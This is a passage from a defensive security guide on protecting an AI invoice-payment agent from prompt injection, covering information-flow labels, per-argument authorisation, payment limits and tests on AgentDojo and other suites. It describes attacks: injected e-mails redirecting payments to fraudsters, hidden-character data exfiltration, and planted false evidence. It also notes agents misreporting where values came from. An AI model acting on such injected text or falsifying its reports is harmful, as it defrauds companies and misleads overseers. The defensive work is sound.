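| Purchase order | Trusted | Accounts, purchasing, the supplier | The text |
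| Internal price list | Trusted | Accounts, purchasing | The text |

The planner fetches the e-mail and receives only variable names. It has the quarantined model classify the message as an ordinary invoice, a change of bank details, a question or something else. The result is "change of bank details", and the company's policy allows further action based on a label from this list. The planner then has the quarantined model extract the amount and the new account number into two more variables, and requests a payment using both.

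Whether the payment goes through depends on which labels the policy checks. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues checked the label on the decision to call the payment tool but ignored the labels on its arguments, such as the account number. That policy allows the payment because the planner decided to pay without reading any injected instruction. The money then goes to the account in the e-mail, which may belong to a fraudster. Girrens and Wang use almost the same example to show that following a correct plan can still mean paying an attacker.

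The stricter version requires every argument to be trusted. It blocks the fraudulent payment, but it also blocks every payment whose amount comes from an invoice, so the workflow could pay almost nothing automatically. FIDES also allows a policy to set a different rule for each argument. The company could require a trusted account number but accept an amount from the invoice after ordinary code has compared it with the purchase order. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, also argues for treating each argument separately. In that system, a value that trusted code has checked for one field is approved only for that field, so approving an amount does not approve its recipient.

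With a separate rule for the account number, the workflow can pay the old account or stop. It needs an endorsement to use the new one. Kolluri and colleagues built a planner called Prudentia, based on FIDES, that can ask the user to endorse a variable hidden from the planner. If the user agrees, the software relabels the contents as trusted and shows them to the planner. In the invoice workflow, the user should endorse only the account number, after checking it against independent evidence, because endorsing the whole e-mail would also mark any instruction hidden in it as trusted.

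The permitted-flow policy determines whether the software can send the reply. If the planner has seen only the request, the kind of message and the purchase order, both accounts staff and the supplier may read what it writes, so the software can send a confirmation. If the planner has also opened the internal price list, only accounts staff may read what it writes, and the software blocks the reply even if it mentions no prices. The planner should therefore open the price list only if the task requires it.

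Values that an agent saves for later need to keep their labels too. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves an invoice's details on Monday and has to pay the invoice on Tuesday. SPA stores the saved value with its original label and shows Tuesday's planner only a description that Monday's planner wrote before any tool ran. Tuesday's plan can use the value by name, and the original restrictions still apply.

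### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025, mainly with GPT-4o, now an old model. They used attacks written with knowledge of the agent's tools. Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner and 21 succeeded against FIDES. No injections succeeded against either planner with policies.

The 21 successful injections show that hiding text isn't enough if the planner can reveal it at any time. In those cases, nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and continuing as normal. Another defence, Tool Filter, did about as well, allowing 20 successful injections. It has the model choose at the start which tools the task needs and removes the others, but it offers no guarantee.

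To get the zero, the researchers reviewed AgentDojo's scores and excluded attacks that only changed the wording of an answer, such as making the assistant recommend a particular place to visit, which FIDES isn't designed to stop. They also marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets. A company has no such list of where attacks will appear, so the result shows what the policies can do when the labels are right.

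The next table gives the percentage of legitimate tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack.

| Setting | Basic, no policies | Basic, with policies | FIDES, no policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail and calendar | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

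Enforcing the policies reduced task completion far less for FIDES than for the basic planner in every setting except travel, where the policies allowed most of the tools the basic planner needed. But a company that replaced an undefended banking agent with FIDES and enforced the policies would see completion fall from 98.8% to 52.5%. Enforcement accounts for 12.5 points of that drop. Hiding the text accounts for the other 33.8, partly because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have.

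OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, handled the variables better. With policies, FIDES on o1 completed 64.5% of e-mail and calendar tasks, 68.0% of travel tasks, 56.2% of banking tasks and 54.3% of Slack tasks. The banking figure equals the share of banking tasks with known steps, which suggests that the policies caused most of the remaining banking failures and that a better model would have gained little there. There was more room for improvement in the e-mail and travel settings, where at least 90% of tasks have known steps.

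The version of FIDES in these tests did not enforce restricted answers, because the researchers thought most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them. The results therefore don't show how many more data-dependent tasks FIDES could complete by restricting answers to yes or no, which an accounts department would most want to know.

Later results are more encouraging. Kolluri and colleagues ran AgentDojo under the same policies with GPT-5. Without human help, a basic planner completed 43.4% of tasks, FIDES 57.1% and Prudentia 72.7%. Prudentia tells the planner what the labels and policies are, and has it explain why it needs to see hidden text before revealing any. The basic planner completed 72.3% when the user approved every action, so on this suite Prudentia finished about as many tasks without approvals.

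Hiding untrusted text from the planner can even help it complete tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use websites. The attacks diverted a basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia. With every model, Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent, apparently because injected text no longer distracted the planner. However, the only two legitimate tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, both have known steps.

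The extra model calls raise the cost. On GPT-4o, a banking task cost an average of 0.38 US cents with a basic planner that enforced policies, 1.54 cents with FIDES and 3.86 cents with Prudentia. For most companies, these amounts are trivial next to the value of an invoice. The added delay could matter more in a workflow where customers are waiting for an answer.

These completion rates don't account for tasks that would fail if the system also checked the account number. SPA checks the arguments of each call, which reduced its completion rate on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, with no successful attacks. On a version that spreads tasks over several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to rejecting plans that pass outside data to actions requiring trusted data. Paying an invoice involves passing data in this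 way, so a company should expect a similar loss unless it writes separate rules for each argument.

### When a label is wrong

The policies depend on correct labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the labels, and the code that carries and checks them, among the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure. An attacker who could change a label from untrusted to trusted would not need to find a way around the policy.

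Mistakes are more likely than tampering. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, data from a tool that a developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public, the most permissive combination. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. For an invoice workflow it clearly should, because a forgotten label would then block a payment, which somebody would notice. Under the current default, the same mistake can let untrusted text through unnoticed.

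A label that is usually right can also be wrong in a particular case. According to Microsoft, GitHub's connection for agents can label everything from a private code repository as trusted and everything from a public one as untrusted. If an employee copies a supplier's document into a private repository, the supplier's text is then labeled as trusted. Costa and colleagues use an e-mail's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although somebody may have shared it more widely since. Missing those extra readers would only block a legitimate message, whereas trusting the supplier's text could let an attack through.

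Companies will be tempted to reduce blocking by upgrading labels automatically, for example by marking a document as trusted after a detector finds no injection in it. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on detectors in this way can weaken the guarantee. If the detector missed an attack, the document would be labeled as trusted and the policy would let the attack through.

Tool descriptions need attention too, because FIDES assumes they are trustworthy. SPA has an optional mode that hides them from the planner. The planner works from a list of abilities derived from the user's request, and the software then matches these to real tools. This removes one route for attackers, but Girrens and Wang found that the matching often failed.

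### When the hidden text corrupts an answer

An injected instruction can still control what the quarantined model writes. If one of three e-mails contains an instruction to produce an empty summary, the model may follow it, and the planner will send the empty summary to the right colleague without detecting the problem. The trusted-action policy will allow this because the planner's decision was trusted, unless the policy also checks the message.

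Labels prevent one serious form of this problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an e-mail assistant whose quarantined model drafts a reply and hides private information in it using invisible characters. A reviewer might miss them. The permitted-flow policy works without detecting them, because the draft's label already excludes anyone who isn't allowed to read all its sources.

Labels don't show whether a summary is accurate. The company could require every outgoing message to contain only trusted text, but then the workflow could never send a summary of anything a supplier wrote. Costa and colleagues suggest displaying the label with the text, so the reader knows the text came from an untrusted source. In the invoice workflow, an employee who sees that a summary is based only on the supplier's e-mail has a reason to open the e-mail before relying on the summary.

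### What an action reveals

FIDES tracks data that the workflow copies into a message, and Costa and colleagues call the resulting guarantee explicit secrecy. FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through covert channels such as the timing of a payment. If the planner delays a payment because of a confidential cash forecast, the supplier can guess that money is short.

Each such choice reveals little, but an attacker who sends many e-mails and watches the responses could learn more. Observing ten separate yes-or-no decisions that depend on private data, for example, would let them distinguish up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities.

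A stronger guarantee would also cover these leaks, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive. It would in effect forbid any action that outsiders can see once the workflow has read anything private. An accounts department could then read its contracts or pay its suppliers, but not both in the same run.

SPA partly does this by labelling choices as well as data. If a plan makes a payment only when the invoice matches the purchase order, the payment inherits the label of that comparison. The comparison is untrusted because it uses the supplier's invoice, so SPA rejects the whole plan if the payment tool requires trusted input. This stricter tracking blocks the basic task of an invoice workflow unless ordinary code performs the comparison and the company endorses the result.

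The company can handle payment timing more simply, by having ordinary code set every payment date from the agreed terms. Then neither the cash forecast nor the supplier's e-mail affects when the supplier is paid.

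## Authorise each action outside the model

A workflow that hides untrusted text from its planner can still go wrong, for example if a developer forgets to label some text as untrusted. The company should assume that the planner's next tool call may be what an attacker wants, and decide how the surrounding software will handle it. For example, software that makes payments can first compare each request with records that outsiders can't edit. This check works the same way whether the planner followed an injected instruction, relied on a false statement or made a mistake.

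### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the incident behind the term. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could save usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, although the customer didn't.

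Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the system, but no way to specify which one it was using for each file. He proposes capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and include permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of typing its name. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

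The invoice workflow is in the compiler's position because it can schedule payments and the supplier can't. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure that starts in an inbox. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent but omits that the user authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify the agent that called it, but has no record that an outsider's message prompted the call.

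Checking the user's own rights prevents some of these failures. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) says that an agent acts as a confused deputy when

*(user, target) ∉ R* but *(agent, target) ∈ R*

where *R* is the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource. In its example, an employee asks to see everybody's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does. If the software applies the employee's permissions instead of the agent's, the request fails. In the invoice workflow, though, the employee who started the task may well have the right to pay suppliers. A payment to a fraudster's account would then pass this test, so the software also has to check the details of the payment.

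### Permission to use a tool and permission for one call

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, separates two controls that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools an agent has (a looser use of "capability" than Hardy's). Per-call authorisation determines whether the software may run a particular call, with specific values, for a given user and task. For example, a workflow may be allowed to use the payment tool but not to send €8,000 to an unverified account.

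Surapani and colleagues argue that enforcement needs a separate component that can refuse a call before it has any effect. A format check would accept a fraudster's account number, because it has the right number of digits, and a rule in the system message has to be interpreted by the same model the attacker is trying to influence.

Mellafe Zuvic's study, published in June 2026, examined the public source code of three sets of tools for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The question was whether, after the model requests a tool call, the software checks the actual values against a policy before running it. All three could limit which tools an agent had. None checked the values by default:

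- **LangChain and LangGraph** look up the tool, usually check that the input has the right form, and run it.
- **LlamaIndex** checks that the named tool exists, then passes it the model's values.
- **Stripe Agent Toolkit** offers a list of permitted actions and keys with restricted rights, but within those limits it forwards the model's amount, currency and customer.

The study then demonstrated the problem with a simulated merchant, using a fixed model output containing a request to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's standard code made the change, and a similar test on LlamaIndex gave the same result. The study didn't run this test on Stripe's toolkit or examine any checks on Stripe's remote server. It presents the findings as gaps that developers have to fill, not as software flaws. A company that has already added its own checks may not have this gap.

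### A decision point in front of the tools

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed fix is ScopeGate, a piece of ordinary code between the model and its tools. It takes a requested call through these steps:

1. **Scope.** The company's policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorisation.** Each restricted argument must match an approved value, such as a verified account number.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number between zero and a set limit.
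4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, trusted software must have supplied a key that identifies the request, so that a repeat doesn't cause a second payment.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

The last step matters because small mistakes in such code can undo its protection. An early version of ScopeGate refused amounts above the ceiling but let through NaN, which means "not a number". A "greater than" comparison with NaN is always false, so the code did not treat NaN as above the ceiling.

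In one test, ScopeGate refused all 48 forbidden calls, including some with disguised account numbers or misspelt tool names. In another, an attacking model was told the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. It produced 29 forbidden calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, as well as nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. In a simulated payment agent, two inexpensive models attempted a forbidden payout in all ten trials after reading what looked like a routine finance update. ScopeGate stopped every attempt and allowed all ten legitimate calls in the comparison.

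These results show that the code works as designed, but refusing every other account is easy if the policy approves only one. It is harder to tell how many legitimate payments such a check would block, and ten legitimate calls are too few to estimate that well. Even if ScopeGate wrongly refused 26% of legitimate calls, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no refusals in ten. A supplier list with hundreds of changing accounts would be a better test.

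The study's most important condition is that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. A supplier record that the workflow can edit is therefore not a safe source of approved accounts.

A check on each call is particularly useful for cheap models, which a company that processes thousands of invoices may well choose. In a related test of 27 models, injected instructions presented the forbidden action as part of the user's task. The cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the leading ones.

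### Few tools and narrow credentials

The simplest control is to remove tools. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether limits still hold when agents pass work to one another, includes a complete policy for paying a company's suppliers. The policy covers 12 tools. The agent may use six straight away, to read the payment queue, purchase orders and delivery records, look for anomalies, prepare a batch of payments and ask the user questions. Four more, including the payment tool, become available only after the user approves the batch. The other two, which search a policy manual and read team announcements, don't look dangerous, but the agent may never use them because the task doesn't need them.

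Removing a powerful tool is safer than expecting the planner to avoid it. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents often choose a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would do. A workflow that only needs to read supplier records shouldn't have a tool that can also edit them.

Credentials need similar limits. A credential is what a program presents to prove its rights, often a token that a service accepts in place of a password. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies give employees broad roles because nobody could reissue their permissions for every task. Software can do this for an agent because the task arrives as text that the software can read. The agent then receives only the credentials its task needs and can't misuse any others, however capable the model is.

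It can be hard to decide what permissions a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* warns that the estimate can be too narrow or too broad, and Surapani and colleagues add that a manipulated request could obtain more authority than the user intended. An invoice workflow can mostly avoid this problem because it does the same job every day. Its developers can write the permissions for "process an invoice" once, in ordinary code, and have the software fill in the supplier and purchase order each time.

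The credential should also expire soon, so that a stolen copy is of little use. With a fixed lifetime, it can remain valid after the invoice is finished or expire halfway through. The software can cancel the credential when the task ends and keep the time limit as a backup.

Even a short-lived token usually permits a kind of action without restricting the details. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises OAuth, the standard many services use to grant programs limited access, for this reason. For example, a token for creating payments allows a payment to anyone. The paper proposes PAuth, which works out from the user's request which operations the agent may perform and with which values. In the paper's tests, which included AgentDojo, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. But a request to "process today's invoices" names no accounts or amounts, so a company still has to decide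 which records may supply them.

### Check each argument against a record

*ToolFence* (2026) points out that if a list of approved tools includes one for sending money, the model can still fill in any recipient. It therefore applies one of three rules to each argument of a tool call. The value must match the user's own request, it must come from a named field in the result of a named tool, or the model may choose it because it gives away no authority. In the invoice workflow, an account number would have to come from the verified-account field of a supplier lookup, while the model could word an internal note freely.

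The rule works only if the field it names is trustworthy. If it accepted an account number from a field that software had extracted from the e-mail, the account would still belong to a fraudster, even though the number had a recorded source.

The company also has to choose where to put the check. Software close to the planner can use the task and the earlier steps in its check, but requests that reach the tool by another route may bypass it. A check close to the payment system is harder to bypass, but the software there often receives only a valid credential and a request. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks in several places. In the invoice workflow, the final check belongs in the payment service, which should hold the only credential for the bank. The workflow's software can attach to each request a task number that the planner can't change, so that the service can look up what the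 employee authorised.

Checking each action outside the model adds little delay. *aiAuthZ* (2026) cites a similar system, the Open Agent Passport, that took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision. In a public challenge, none of 879 attacks succeeded against it, though it was running a restrictive policy. *aiAuthZ* also describes two weaknesses of such systems. An attacker who takes over the software around the agent can bypass the check, and several permitted calls can together produce an unwanted result.

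### Limit totals as well as single payments

A ceiling on each payment doesn't limit the number of payments. If the ceiling is *c*, the workflow can make at most *n* payments a day, and all of them together may not exceed a budget *B*, the most it can lose in a day is

*min(n × c, B)*

With a ceiling of €10,000 per payment and 200 payments a day, the company could lose up to €2 million a day. A daily budget of €150,000 limits the loss to that amount. The company can also set a separate limit for each supplier, based on what it has ordered from that supplier.

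*TraceGrant* (2026) ties each action to an open obligation (such as an unpaid invoice), evidence for the action's arguments and the remaining budget. Once the workflow has paid the invoice, no open obligation justifies a second payment, even if the second request would pass every other check.

Limits also block legitimate work. Many companies pay most of their suppliers at the end of the month, so a limit based on an average day would delay legitimate payments just when the accounts department is busiest. The software should base each day's limit on the payments due that day.

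### Limit where messages can go

For the reply tool, the software should take the recipient's address from the supplier record and ignore any other address in the e-mail, even if the sender asks for replies to go there.

One fixed list of approved recipients for the whole workflow is too crude. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Progent, a system that checks tool calls against written rules. In the paper's test tasks, one colleague's address is sometimes the recipient the user wants and sometimes the one the attacker wants. Including her on the list lets the attack succeed, but leaving her off makes the legitimate tasks fail. On this test set, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but let only 69.2% of legitimate runs through. The invoice workflow can use a much shorter list for each task, containing only the contacts of the supplier whose invoice it is processing.

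Outgoing web requests need limits too, because a link or image can carry data out. A company can route them through a proxy, a server that forwards only the requests its rules allow. The rules should list exact services, because in EchoLeak the data left through a Microsoft domain already on the approved list.

### The right recipient can still get the wrong information

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether office agents disclose too much when nobody is attacking them. In each of 125 simulated cases, an agent had to find information and send it to someone, such as a manager, a colleague or an outside partner. The search results normally contained four items the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't see, such as the price at which a negotiator would walk away.

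The nine models, released between 2024 and 2025, disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 27.8% of cases, while passing on 93.0% of the necessary items. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest disclosure rate but passed on only 53.1% of the necessary items. Messages to outsiders generally leaked less than messages within the company, though GPT-5 still disclosed something sensitive in 16.7% of the cases involving outsiders.

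Instructing GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information cut its leak rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also reduced the share of necessary items it passed on to 81.0%. The leak rate rose when users asked it to be thorough, and nearly doubled when they listed sources for it to consult. The test used invented data, and another model graded the messages, agreeing with human judges 83% to 91% of the time. Newer models may leak less, but recipient rules can't solve this problem because the agent was writing to the right person in every case.

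The best protection for the invoice workflow is to keep internal prices and negotiation notes out of the task, so that the model can't disclose them. If the task needs them, information-flow control can use reader labels to block a message that would disclose them. Routine confirmations don't need a model, because ordinary code can put the invoice number, amount and payment date into a fixed template.

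### Connections through the Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as access to an accounting system, for the agent's software to call. The MCP project released a new version in July 2026, when developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

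Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued for that server. To call another service, such as the accounting system, the server must obtain a separate token rather than pass on the agent's. Otherwise the accounting system might assume that the server had already checked the request, and could record the wrong caller in its logs. The guidance also recommends short-lived tokens.

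However, MCP doesn't check whether a payment is proper. The July version puts the tool's name in a header, a short label outside the main message, so that a gateway can approve or refuse calls without reading the rest. The header names the payment tool but doesn't contain the account number, so a gateway that reads only the header can control access to the tool, but another component has to check the payment details. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's stated permissions, without further checks on the server, as a common mistake.

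According to a copy of the Model Context Protocol specification from mid-July 2026, shortly before the new release, authorisation was optional for developers. If a server doesn't specify which permissions a request needs, the agent's software asks for every permission the server lists. A company that runs its own server should list only low-risk read permissions and have the agent request more when a task requires them.

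Servers sometimes give the agent an identifier for work in progress, such as a batch of payments, and the model sends that identifier back as an ordinary argument. Injected text could lead the model to send the identifier of a different batch, so the server should check that the batch belongs to the user and task behind the call.

### Learn the limits from past runs

Writing rules takes time, and developers can't foresee every legitimate request. Agent-Sentry, which Sequeira and colleagues introduced in March 2026, instead learns what an agent normally does. It records the order of the agent's tool calls and the source of each argument, and uses past legitimate runs and attacks to judge new calls. If the result is inconclusive, it checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, appeared in earlier legitimate runs and now come from a trusted source. A language model judges the remaining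 cases by comparing the call with the user's request.

In its headline result, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of attacks and let 95.1% of legitimate runs through, but the researchers had fitted the rules to the same runs they used for the test. The next table adds results on runs the system had not seen. AgentDyn is another test suite, with tasks in shopping, daily life and software projects, and Agent-Sentry Bench is a larger set of runs that the researchers generated.

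| Version | Test runs | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, already seen | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Rules | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, unseen | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Trained classifier | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, unseen | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Rules | Agent-Sentry Bench, unseen | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| Trained classifier | Agent-Sentry Bench, unseen | 96.8% | 96.4% |

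The trained classifier did poorly on AgentDojo and AgentDyn because it needs a lot of data, and each agent had few legitimate runs to train it on. A company with a year of invoices would have more legitimate runs, but it would also need recorded attacks, probably from its own tests.

These percentages differ from the attack success rate and task completion rate. The test included only attacks that had already worked on an undefended agent. If 20% of attacks work without a defence and Agent-Sentry blocks 93.2% of those, the attack success rate is about 1.4%. The researchers also replayed recorded runs, so an allowed run is one that had already succeeded and that Agent-Sentry did not block.

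Agent-Sentry relies partly on the agent to report where each value came from. It checks these reports against the text of earlier results, which catches only some of the false ones. Sequeira and colleagues also say that its final judge won't reliably stop a realistic fake invoice containing the attacker's account number. An accounts department could use Agent-Sentry to notice unusual behaviour, but it would still need a firm rule for account numbers.

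### The rule for paying an invoice

Suppose the workflow's payment tool is called `schedule_payment`. In many systems, such a tool would take an account number, an amount and a date, all of which the model fills in. The company can redesign it to accept only an invoice number and a purchase order number. An injected instruction then has nowhere to put an account number, and the payment service finds the account itself:

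*account = V(S(o))*

Here *o* is the purchase order, *S(o)* is the supplier named on it, and *V* looks up that supplier's verified account. The e-mail can influence which purchase order the workflow picks, but it can't change the account that belongs to it. The service takes the other details from these sources:

| Detail | Source | Condition for paying |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Purchase order | The order is open and part of the employee's task |
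| Account number | Verified field of the supplier record | No change of account is waiting for confirmation |
| Amount | Invoice | It is within the payment limits and no more than the company still owes for goods received |
| Date | Agreed payment terms | Ordinary code calculates it |
| Payment reference | Purchase order number | Ordinary code writes it |

If any value is missing or any condition fails, the service doesn't pay.

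The workflow must not be able to write to the verified field. When it reads an e-mail with new bank details, it may save the new account number in a separate field for unconfirmed changes. An entry in that field can stop a payment, but no payment can use the account number from it.

If the e-mail comes from a fraudster, the service finds the unconfirmed change and holds the payment. If injected text causes the planner to request payment to a different supplier, the service rejects the request unless that supplier's order is part of the same task. Even then, it pays only what the company owes, on the normal date and to that supplier's own account. A second request for the same invoice fails because the company no longer owes anything on the order.

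Under this rule, anyone who can send a believable notice of new bank details can delay a supplier's payment. The company could let the service keep paying the old account, but if the notice is genuine, the supplier may have closed that account. The rule also doesn't prevent payment to a false account number that an employee has already entered as verified.

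## Decide safely when the evidence itself may be false

The payment service uses only verified account numbers, so a fraudster now has to get a false number verified. Someone has to decide whether the supplier's notice is true, and the notice is part of the evidence. Many workflows exist to make decisions like this, such as assessing insurance claims, job applications or security incident reports. These workflows can't hide the outside text from whatever makes the decision, because the decision is about that text.

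### When the model has to read the evidence

Evidence manipulation, which Qu and colleagues call judgement manipulation, leads an agent to the wrong conclusion even though it correctly treats the content as data. For example, a shopping agent may buy a poor product because someone planted flattering reviews, even though it makes the kind of purchase the user wanted and uses a tool it was allowed to use. In a hijack, by contrast, the agent mistakes data for a command.

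Designs such as CaMeL and FIDES protect the choice of tool and the values in each call, but they don't protect a judgement that depends on untrusted text. Qu and colleagues rated 11 defence systems and found that none fully protects judgement. Five give partial protection, mainly by detecting or filtering suspicious content, and the other six, including CaMeL, give none.

Well-made false evidence can have a large effect on a model's judgments and advice. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models false news claims, with and without fabricated supporting evidence. Other models had written the evidence and revised it until it no longer conflicted with well-known facts. On a scale from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), the evidence raised GPT-5's average score for the subtlest claims from 1.94 to 3.91. In 29% of cases across the study, it turned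 cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, into riskier advice.

GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But human experts also rated 89.5% of the fabricated evidence as credible, so careful reading alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Planted documents in two test workflows

Wu and colleagues traced planted documents through to the actions they caused. They tested Jev, a typed decision model, meaning it chooses from a fixed list of options and gives each one a probability. TypeSafe AI released Jev in early access in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026).

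The researchers built two synthetic workflows with ten tasks each. In one, Jev decided whether to send a document in full, send an edited version or refuse. In the other, it decided whether to close a security incident, queue it for investigation or escalate it as urgent. Every task contained a coded term that Jev could interpret only with a reference document. For instance, the document might define a code in an incident report as ongoing data theft, which required escalation under the policy.

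They ran each task three times per condition, which gave 60 trials, and made 1,659 model calls in all. Ordinary code carried out Jev's choices on test files without access to the correct answers. A separate program then checked the files and kept four counts:

- **Wrong choices**, where Jev selected an action that the policy didn't allow.
- **Wrong executions**, where the software carried out such an action.
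- **Security violations**, where the result broke a specified security rule.
- **Correct executions**, where the software carried out a permitted action.

These counts can differ. Escalating a harmless incident is a wrong execution but not a security violation, because the rule only forbids treating an incident as less serious than it is. Another control can also block a choice, which prevents a wrong execution if the choice was wrong but reduces the number of correct executions if it was right.

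Without planted documents, all 60 trials ended in correct executions. The researchers then planted a document that falsely explained the coded terms. The search retrieved it in all 60 trials, and it caused five wrong executions. All five were security violations that left an urgent incident in the ordinary investigation queue. In another condition, the researchers also planted a second document designed to help the search find the false one. The false text then appeared in 57 trials and caused one violation, so the second document didn't help the attack in this test.

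The same false explanation did far more damage when it appeared in the developer's instructions, causing wrong executions in all 60 trials and security violations in 30. Outsiders normally can't edit those instructions. A company should therefore keep its decision rules somewhere neither outsiders nor the workflow can write to.

### A gate that removes one source at a time

Wu and colleagues also tested a source-exclusion gate, which checks whether a decision depends on any one untrusted source. For each untrusted source in the search results, the software removes all of that source's documents from the store, repeats the search and asks Jev again. It carries out the original decision only if Jev chooses the same action every time.

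The gate stopped the one wrong execution caused by the planted pair. It also withheld 10 correct executions in that condition and 16 when there were no planted documents. Twelve of those 16 were due to a design mistake. The search had found no untrusted sources, so the gate had nothing to remove and treated the missing comparison as a failed check. The researchers changed the rule to let such decisions through.

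| Documents | Gate | Correct executions | Wrong executions | Nothing executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Original | 44 | 0 | 16 |
| Clean | Repaired | 56 | 0 | 4 |
| Planted pair | None | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Planted pair | Original | 49 | 0 | 11 |
| Planted pair | Repaired | 49 | 0 | 11 |

In the planted-pair condition, even the repaired gate prevented ten correct executions along with one wrong one. That could be worthwhile if the wrong action is a large payment, but one prevented error is too little evidence to estimate how well the gate works.

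An invoice workflow could use such a gate for only some decisions. The gate would block every ordinary payment, because removing the supplier's documents would remove the invoice. However, the company would want it to block any change of bank details based only on the supplier's message.

### How much correct evidence helps

In another test, Wu and colleagues placed the documents directly in Jev's input so that the search couldn't affect the result. They varied whether the input contained the false explanation and whether it contained the correct reference document.

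| Other document in the input | Wrong executions without the correct reference | Wrong executions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 60 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| False explanation | 119 of 120 | 55 of 120 |

The correct reference prevented 64 errors when the false explanation was present, but also 60 when there was no attack. Most of its benefit therefore came from giving Jev information it needed even without an attack. The false explanation raised the error rate by about 49 percentage points without the reference and by about 46 points with it.

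These results are exploratory. The researchers chose three comparisons in advance to test for statistical significance, including whether correct evidence gives specific protection against false text, and none was significant. They had also used the 20 tasks during development, and they tested only one version of one model.

Still, the 55 errors suggest that a model given a true record and a false document can't be relied on to choose correctly between them. If the company already knows which source should settle a question, ordinary code can make that choice instead.

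### A valid answer can still be wrong

Jev can't return an action outside its list, and restricting answers in a similar way keeps injected text away from a planner. But a format check only shows that the answer is one of the permitted options, so "approve" passes the check even when the claim is fraudulent.

*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's answer can have a valid format and still be wrong. The researchers gave typed decision models 1,200 yes-or-no questions, a quarter of them about matching invoices to records. Each option had a name and a written definition. The researchers swapped the definitions, so that "yes" meant "no", and stated this in the input. A model that followed the definitions would have changed the name it returned. Every answer had a valid format, but Laya, an open model, kept the same name in 92.7% of the invoice questions,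 effectively reversing its decision. When the options were called 0 and 1, the figure was 2.7%. Jev reversed 32.5% of all its decisions with yes and no, and 2.1% with 0 and 1.

A company might give an ordinary word an unusual meaning, such as using "approved" for an invoice that still needs a second check. Sun and colleagues recommend neutral names for options, with the meaning in the definitions. Neutral names need testing too, because replacing the original names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8% on questions with three or more options.

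### Check the claim against an independent record

A workflow can avoid many difficult judgements by asking the model a narrower question. In a customer-service example from TypeSafe, described by AI Engineer, Jev estimates whether a customer wants a refund. Ordinary code then uses the company's records, not the customer's message, to check whether the customer is eligible, and applies the refund limit.

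Asking a model whether a document looks fraudulent is a poor substitute for checking it against a record. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) tested models on misleading corporate financial reports from cases in which regulators had taken action. Even strong models had limited ability to connect the figures, management's explanations and the methods of fraud.

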